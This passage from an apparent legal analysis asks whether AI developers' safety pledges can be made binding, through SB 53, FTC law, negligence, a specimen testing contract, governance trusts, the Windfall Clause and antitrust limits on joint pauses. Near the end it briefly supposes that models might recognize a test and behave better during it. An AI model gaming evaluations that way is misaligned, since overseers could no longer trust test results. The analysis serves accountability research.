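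Competition is the other explanation for weaker promises, and its effect is hard to separate from the law's. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that rates AI companies on safety, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause, as KQED reported. OpenAI added its exception for careless rivals in April 2025, months before California passed SB 53, which lets the state fine companies for breaking their promises. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had already concluded that the 2025 version "isn't much of a commitment". Anthropic blamed competition when it dropped its own promise.

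SB 53 may still apply to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. The act defines a framework as documented "protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", which fits the older document well. OpenAI has also written that the two documents "together describe OpenAI's practices". The attorney general could argue that a company cannot escape its duty to follow its framework by choosing which document to label as the framework. OpenAI would answer that the act requires one published framework and that it has clearly identified that document. The act's ban on false statements is a safer basis for a claim, because it covers anything OpenAI tells the public about managing catastrophic risk, including in a voluntary policy.

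### Broken promises as deception

Laws against deceiving consumers are much older than SB 53 and apply to voluntary policies too. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the main federal law of this kind, treats a statement or omission as deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect their choices. The FTC does not have to prove that the company intended to mislead or that any particular customer relied on the statement.

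The FTC has applied this test to voluntary codes. In 2012 Google agreed to pay $22.5 million over tracking users of Apple's Safari browser, and one of the FTC's allegations was that Google had misrepresented its compliance with an advertising industry code. After the White House announced AI companies' voluntary commitments in July 2023, some lawyers argued that the FTC could bring similar cases against those companies, since a company that announced a commitment and then ignored it would be misleading its customers.

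The argument is sound in principle, but the 2023 text is too vague to make it easy to use. The FTC would have a stronger case with a specific statement about current practice, such as a claim that outsiders test every model before release. It would also have to show that the promise mattered to customers. A bank choosing a model to handle its accounts may well care about the developer's security, but few people choose a chatbot because of a promise to pause training.

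Companies can also avoid the problem by announcing a change before they act on it. In 2004 the FTC acted against Gateway Learning, which sold the *Hooked on Phonics* reading program, for renting out customers' personal information after promising not to share it. The company had rewritten its privacy policy and applied the new version to information it had collected under the old one. A developer that announces a weaker safety framework for future models differs from Gateway because it usually has not taken anything from customers in return for the old framework.

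For a first offense, the FTC can usually obtain only an order telling the company to stop, but the order often lasts 20 years and violating it can bring large penalties. Google paid $22.5 million for violating an earlier order, and Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 for the same reason. An FTC order could therefore attach serious penalties to a voluntary safety commitment. Only the FTC can enforce the federal law, so the public would depend on it to act.

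The FTC has brought cases over exaggerated claims for AI products, including one against DoNotPay, which advertised a "robot lawyer". It does not appear to have charged any developer with breaking a safety commitment. In the fall of 2026, Duball noted reports that the FTC was likely to escalate an investigation of OpenAI and other developers, but the legal basis was unclear. California's claim in November that OpenAI misled the public is closer to the 2023 argument, although it relies on state law.

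### Reasonable care

Someone injured by an AI system could use a safety commitment in a negligence claim, which requires proof that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the harm. As Wildeford noted, courts look partly at what similar companies do. Suppose five of the six leading developers test whether their models can help attack hospital computers, and the sixth does not. If hackers then use the sixth developer's model to shut down a hospital and a patient dies, the family's lawyers could point to what the other five did. The sixth developer would argue that the hackers were to blame and that the test might have found nothing.

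Companies cannot lower the standard of care just by all promising less. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held a tug owner liable for coal barges lost in a storm because its tugs had no working radios and missed the weather warnings. Few tug owners supplied radios, but Judge Learned Hand wrote that a whole industry may be slow to adopt a sensible precaution and that courts decide what is reasonable. A jury could likewise decide that a developer should have tested a model even if every developer had stopped doing so.

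Courts often let jurors see a company's own policy, but breaking it does not automatically amount to negligence, because that would penalize a company for setting itself a higher standard than the law requires. The policy can still be damaging evidence. Not For Private Gain reports that OpenAI had publicly stressed the importance of monitoring the AI systems it uses internally, then acknowledged that one of its main monitoring tools "did not run on the evaluations in this incident", referring to the Hugging Face attack. If Hugging Face sued, it could use both statements.

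SB 53 might strengthen such claims. In California, a person who breaks a statute is presumed careless if the violation caused the kind of injury the statute was meant to prevent, to someone it was meant to protect. A victim could argue that a developer that ignored its framework broke SB 53 and should have to prove it was careful. A judge might hesitate to accept this, because the legislature normally sets the standard in such cases, and here the developer wrote it.

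## How could a safety pledge be written so that it binds?

A developer can bind itself without new legislation. It can sign a contract with a named charity, promise something an outsider could check, and agree in advance what happens if it breaks the promise. Building contracts and merger agreements routinely include terms like these.

### A specimen clause

Suppose a developer is willing to let an outside laboratory test its strongest models before release, and to pay a safety charity if it skips the test. The agreement could be about this long:

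> 1. We, the Company, will not release a Covered Model until the Tester tells us and the Charity in writing that it has finished the tests on the attached list.
> 2. For each early release, we will pay the Charity $5 million within 30 days. The Charity will spend it on testing that model and reducing any danger it finds.
> 3. A Covered Model is a new model that beats all our earlier ones on any benchmark on the list. The Tester runs the benchmarks. We release a model when anyone outside the Company, or more than 100 of our staff, can use it.
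> 4. We will give the Tester full access to every new model, and tell the Charity the planned date, at least 30 days before release. If the Tester runs late and we did not cause the delay, we may go ahead.
> 5. In return, the Charity will pay the Tester. Both will keep our secrets, but the Tester may publish its results 90 days after release.
> 6. We may change the list only if the Tester agrees that the new tests are at least as good at finding the same dangers. This agreement ends on December 31, 2029.
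> 7. We mean this to bind us in law, whatever we say elsewhere. We will not transfer a Covered Model to anyone who has not signed the same promise.
> 8. The Charity may sue us in its own name in the San Francisco Superior Court, and may ask the judge to stop an early release. If it does not act within 60 days, the Second Charity may.

| Part of the agreement | Weakness in existing commitments |
|---|---|
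| A named charity that can sue (8) | Companies publish safety frameworks for everyone, so nobody in particular can enforce them |
| The charity pays for the tests (5) | Companies got nothing in exchange for their promises, and they hire their own auditors |
| Benchmarks and a limit of 100 staff (3) | "Acceptable risk" is whatever the developer decides, and OpenAI and its critics disagreed about what its framework required for internal use |
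| Thirty days' notice (4) | An evaluator may learn about a skipped test only after the release |
| The Tester must agree to changes (6) | Anthropic could drop its promise to pause by following its own procedure |
| "We mean this to bind us" (7) | Companies call their commitments voluntary, and Moderna's standard wording for investors undid its patent pledge |
| A fixed sum (2) | Hardly anyone can prove what they lost when a company skipped a test |
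| Each release counts separately (2) | Musk lost because he sued too late over a gradual change |

The charity's promise to pay the Tester is consideration, so an American judge could treat the document as an ordinary contract without looking for reliance. In England the developer could sign it as a deed instead. *England & Wales & Windfalls*, a legal analysis of another kind of AI pledge, suggests using both consideration and a deed in case a court finds fault with one.

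The second charity is a precaution, because the first might also receive donations from the developer and be reluctant to sue. If the developer might go bankrupt, it could deposit the $5 million with a bank that pays out when the Tester certifies that a release was early.

The agreement is limited because a developer is required to let the Tester finish but not to pass. It could release a model that did badly, knowing that the results would come out 90 days later. A stricter version would forbid the release of any model above a stated danger score, but fewer developers would sign it, and experts would first have to agree on the score.

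### How large can the payment be?

Courts enforce an agreed payment for breaking a contract if it is a reasonable estimate of the loss, but not if it is a penalty meant to frighten someone into keeping a promise. Under the Restatement, the sum must be reasonable in light of the expected or actual loss and the difficulty of proving it. California presumes that a sum agreed between businesses is valid, but its supreme court struck down a lender's charge of six months' interest in *Ridgley v. Topa Thrift & Loan* (1998) because the charge in effect punished borrowers for one late payment.

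An agreed sum, like ordinary damages, is measured against the charity's loss, not the public's. If the charity would have paid $250,000 for a test, a $1 billion payment for skipping it would look like a punishment. The specimen therefore requires the charity to spend the money on testing the released model, which gives it a real cost that both sides can estimate in advance. Under the Restatement, an agreed sum is unenforceable if the promisee clearly lost nothing.

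Courts can uphold a very large agreed payment if the stakes for the two sides are large enough. In *Brazen v. Bell Atlantic* (1997), Delaware's highest court upheld a $550 million fee for backing out of a merger, about 2% of Bell Atlantic's market value. A small charity could not show a loss anywhere near that size.

English law allows larger sums. Since a 2015 UK Supreme Court decision, an agreed sum is an unenforceable penalty only if it is out of all proportion to the other side's legitimate interest in seeing the promise kept. The court upheld an £85 charge for overstaying in a free car park, although the overstay had cost the parking company nothing. A safety charity clearly has a legitimate interest in having models tested, so it could probably justify far more than $5 million in an English court.

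A developer could avoid the penalty rule altogether by promising either to have the model tested or to pay a fee. In *Blank v. Borden* (1974), California's supreme court treated the fee a homeowner owed for taking a house off the market early as the price of an option, not as a penalty. But under such a pledge, releasing the model untested would not break the contract if the developer paid, so the charity could not ask a judge to stop the release. That is a serious loss, because a company that expects to earn billions from a model would be deterred more by the threat of a court order than by a fee.

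### Ben & Jerry's and the right to sue

When Unilever bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it made a written promise about the company's social mission. Section 6.14 of the merger agreement gave an independent board "primary responsibility" for the mission and for protecting the brand, while Unilever controlled finance and operations and appointed the chief executive. According to *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026), nine of the eleven seats belonged to independent directors who chose their own successors. Unilever could remove an independent director only if a majority of them asked it to. The agreement also said that Ben & Jerry's would be entitled to an injunction if Unilever broke it.

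Unilever and Ben & Jerry's independent board kept their disagreements private for about twenty years. In July 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in the Israeli-occupied West Bank, and at least half a dozen American states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities. Unilever transferred the Israeli business to the local licensee in 2022, against the board's wishes. The independent directors sued, then settled that December. Unilever promised to respect the board's authority and to pay $5 million to human rights groups chosen by the board's chair, subject to Unilever's reasonable consent.

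The directors sued again in November 2024. They alleged that Unilever had blocked statements about Gaza and President Trump, forced out a chief executive who supported the company's activism, and missed payments due under the settlement. Unilever denied censoring the company and said the chief executive had resigned voluntarily.

In 2025 Unilever spun off its ice cream brands as The Magnum Ice Cream Company. Magnum rewrote Ben & Jerry's bylaws to limit independent directors to nine years, counting years already served, and to require them to sign its code of conduct. The limit removed three directors, including the chair, Anuradha Mittal, and the others resigned rather than sign. By late January 2026 six of the eight board members had gone, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry’s Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026). The Ben & Jerry's Foundation, a charity the company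 had funded, joined a lawsuit against Magnum after Magnum stopped paying it, as The Spokesman-Review's *Ben & Jerry’s Foundation joins lawsuit challenging The Magnum Ice Cream Company* reported.

On August 21, 2026, Judge Kevin Castel dismissed seven of the ten claims and part of an eighth. He held that the merger agreement did not let the directors or the Foundation sue on the company's behalf. He acknowledged that the board's authority and the limits on its power to sue were "in tension" (Inklebarger, 2026, *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry’s claims against Unilever*), but he read the agreement's list of the board's powers as complete, and the list did not include a right to sue.

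The directors conceded in their *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2026), filed jointly with the Ben & Jerry’s Foundation, that the board was not a party to the merger agreement. They argued that the promise would be worthless if only Unilever, or a chief executive it had appointed, could decide to sue Unilever. This is a strong criticism of the agreement, but the drafters could have prevented the problem with one sentence.

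Claims Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026) reports that the directors can still sue on their own behalf over missed payments and challenge the new eligibility rules for the board. The payments come from the 2022 settlement, which the directors signed as parties. The claims they lost, which made up most of their case, relied on a contract they had not signed.

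Days after the ruling, Ben & Jerry's named three new independent directors and signaled that it would replace the Foundation. Co-founder Ben Cohen said in *Ben & Jerry’s legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga* (Wells-Spackman, 2026) that the company had added the directors improperly. A spokesperson answered that the appointments followed the merger agreement. The rest of the case continues.

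### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic has tried to protect its mission through its corporate structure. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, set up in 2023, holds a special class of shares that lets it elect a majority of the company's directors. The trustees serve one-year terms and choose their successors. Their task is to serve Anthropic's public purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

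The trust is a purpose trust, which exists to pursue an aim and has no named beneficiaries who could sue. It isn't a charitable trust, so the attorney general's power over charities does not cover it. Anthropic's legal advisers have said that the company can enforce the trust's terms, and so can groups of stockholders that have owned a large enough stake for long enough. But the Harvard Law Review's *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025) points out that stockholders might sue trustees who harm the company but are unlikely to sue trustees who allow an unsafe and profitable strategy.

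A supermajority of stockholders can also terminate the trust's power through what Fried and Reiter call a "kill switch", though they wrote in May 2026 that its full details were not public. If votes are counted as in an ordinary shareholder vote, outside investors could not use the switch without the founders, who hold just over half the votes, but the founders would need only some of the investors to agree.

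| Arrangement | What it controls | Who can enforce it | Who can end or weaken it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben & Jerry's independent board | Social mission and brand | Mostly Ben & Jerry's itself, which its parent controls | The parent has changed the rules for directors, who are challenging this in court |
| Anthropic's trust | The choice of most directors | The company and some large, long-term stockholders | A supermajority of stockholders |
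| OpenAI's nonprofit and its safety committee | The choice of directors, and approval of safety decisions | Attorneys general of California and Delaware | The nonprofit's board, after notifying the attorneys general |
| The specimen agreement | The release of untested models | Either of two charities | Nobody alone before the end of 2029, though the Company and the Charity could agree to end it |

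Anthropic could fix much of the enforcement problem without changing who owns the company. The person who creates a purpose trust can choose who may enforce it, so Anthropic could ask for the terms to name a safety charity as an enforcer. But the charity could only make the trustees do their job, which is to choose directors, and those directors might never stop a release. A contract about testing is much narrower, but it sets out what must happen before a particular model is released.

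### Promising to give away a windfall

In 2020 Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute proposed the Windfall Clause, under which developers would promise to give away part of any extreme profits they later made from AI. The share would rise with the size of the profits relative to world economic output. One schedule in their report takes nothing from profits below 0.1% of world output, 1% of profits between 0.1% and 1%, 20% of those between 1% and 10%, and half of anything above that.

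Suppose world output is $100 trillion and a developer makes a profit of $2 trillion in a year. It would owe nothing on the first $100 billion, $9 billion on the next $900 billion, and $200 billion on the last $1 trillion, for a total of $209 billion, or about 10% of its profit.

*England & Wales & Windfalls*, whose author shelved the project in 2023, examined whether English law would enforce such a promise. A deed or a small payment from the charity is enough to make the agreement binding. The author is most concerned about remedies, because damages might not compensate the charity and a judge might refuse to order the company to comply.

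That concern seems overstated when a developer has earned the profits and won't pay, because the charity could sue for the fixed sum as a debt without having to prove a loss. The greater danger is that the profits never reach the company that signed. A developer could move its most valuable system to another company in the same group, and the charity would have to prove what the first company would otherwise have earned.

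American courts read a duty of good faith into contracts, which might stop a maneuver like this. English judges have been hostile to such duties, so the paper recommends stating the agreement's purpose at the start and banning the most likely evasions. For example, the developer might have to give a day's notice before it transfers intellectual property in exchange for shares, so that the charity has time to ask for an injunction. The paper also advises foreign developers not to choose English law. The specimen testing agreement relies much less on good faith, so English law might suit it better.

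Directors may object that they have no right to give away so much of the stockholders' money. English courts would probably accept the promise if the directors honestly believed that it would help the company succeed, for instance by attracting staff and reducing political risk. Delaware requires a company's gifts to be reasonable. In *Theodora Holding Corp. v. Henderson* (1969), a Delaware court upheld a $528,000 gift and used the limit on tax deductions for gifts, then 5% of a company's income, as a guide. The limit is now 10%, so $209 billion out of $2 trillion would be close to it.

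The directors' best answer is that a court should judge the promise by its expected cost when they made it. For a company with a 1% chance of owing $209 billion, that cost was about $2 billion, and the company got goodwill in return. This argument weakens as the chance of a windfall rises, so a promise that looked cheap in 2020 could be very expensive now.

Public benefit corporations such as Anthropic and OpenAI have more freedom, because their directors must also weigh a public purpose. In July 2026 a Delaware judge ruled on the sale of such a company in *Drakes Landing Associates v. Tilden Park Capital Management*. Fenwick's *Delaware Court of Chancery Exempts PBC Directors from Revlon Duties* (2026) describes the ruling as freeing directors from the duty to get stockholders the best price. If directors may accept a lower price for the whole company, they can probably promise to give away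 part of a profit it is unlikely to make. No leading developer appears to have signed a Windfall Clause.

### Pausing if rivals pause

Anthropic said it dropped its promise to pause partly because careful developers would fall behind careless ones. Developers could avoid this by making their promises depend on each other, as donors to a college sometimes did.

Six developers could draft one agreement that binds nobody until at least five have signed. If an outside tester then certified that any signer's model had crossed a stated danger threshold, all signers would have to stop training larger models for 90 days. Any signer could leave if the tester certified that another had cheated.

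An agreement among developers would solve two problems that defeat most claims over safety commitments. Each developer's promise would be consideration for the others', and each developer would be a promisee with money at stake. If one company kept training while its rivals paused, the rivals would have a strong reason to sue and could show lost sales. The agreement would not bind companies that refused to sign, including developers in other countries, so signers would probably insist on a right to withdraw if one of those companies took the lead.

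Competition law is a serious obstacle, because rivals who agree to stop developing better products look much like a cartel. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The US Supreme Court held that they could not justify a restraint by arguing that competition itself was dangerous. Developers who agreed not to race because racing is dangerous would be making nearly the same argument.

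A public offer to coordinate with competitors can lead to antitrust action even if nobody accepts it. In 2006 the FTC acted against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupons, because its chief executive had used a call with stock analysts to signal that it would end a price war if its main rival cooperated. A pledge such as "We will pause if our competitors do" has a similar structure, though regulators may be less suspicious of a company that has no plan to raise prices.

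According to *England & Wales & Windfalls*, even one company's public announcement can count as a forbidden "concerted practice" in Britain if it reduces rivals' uncertainty about how the company will behave. The agreement would be void, and fines can reach 10% of worldwide turnover. The paper therefore advises developers who sign a Windfall Clause not to publicize it or urge others to sign. That advice suits a safety pledge poorly, because such a pledge works partly by putting pressure on other companies. The paper considers the risk small for the Windfall Clause, which takes a share of profits and leaves companies free to compete. A joint pause would be much riskier.

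Developers can reduce their antitrust risk. Courts are more tolerant of shared safety standards than of joint pauses, so rivals could agree to have an outside laboratory test all their models and leave each company to decide when to release. Before signing a pause agreement, they could ask the US Justice Department whether it would object, but its answer would not stop customers from suing for triple damages. An exemption passed by Congress would be the most reliable protection. Encouragement from the White House would not be enough, since the Supreme Court held in 1940 that federal officials' knowledge and approval did not excuse price-fixing by oil companies.

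### The case against binding pledges

A binding promise may turn out to be a mistake. If OpenAI had signed a contract in 2015 to publish all its technology, which many people then saw as the safe choice, it might now have to release models that can break into company networks. A developer that promises today to run a particular test could find in two years that its models recognize the test and behave better during it.

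Giving power to independent guardians instead of writing fixed rules also has risks. Fried and Reiter argue that guardians can harm investors and defeat their own purpose, and they think this happened at Ben & Jerry's. The board wanted to end sales in the West Bank, but the Israeli licensee ended up with a permanent right to sell there. Fried and Reiter put OpenAI's 2023 crisis in the same category, since most of the directors who fired Sam Altman over concerns that included safety soon lost their own seats.

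Two companies are not much evidence, and Fried was an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes. The Ben & Jerry's case also supports the opposite conclusion. The directors lost the West Bank dispute because Unilever transferred the business over their objections, and a clear right to stop the transfer would have made that harder. But Unilever did face a backlash, and a developer's investors would have good reason to fear one too.

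Binding promises put careful developers at a disadvantage, because keeping them might delay every release by a month while careless competitors face no delay. Companies may also promise less if their promises are legally enforceable.

Good drafting can reduce these risks. The specimen agreement expires after a few years, and an outside tester can approve better tests. The agreement covers only a step before release, not the level of risk that society should accept. A mistake would also do limited harm, because a developer that decided a required test was useless would lose at most a month waiting for it. A developer bound by a promise to stop training could lose most of its business, so that promise needs much more certainty about the threshold.

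These limits make the agreement less ambitious than developers' published promises. But a company that already tells the public it lets outsiders test its models would give up little by signing it.
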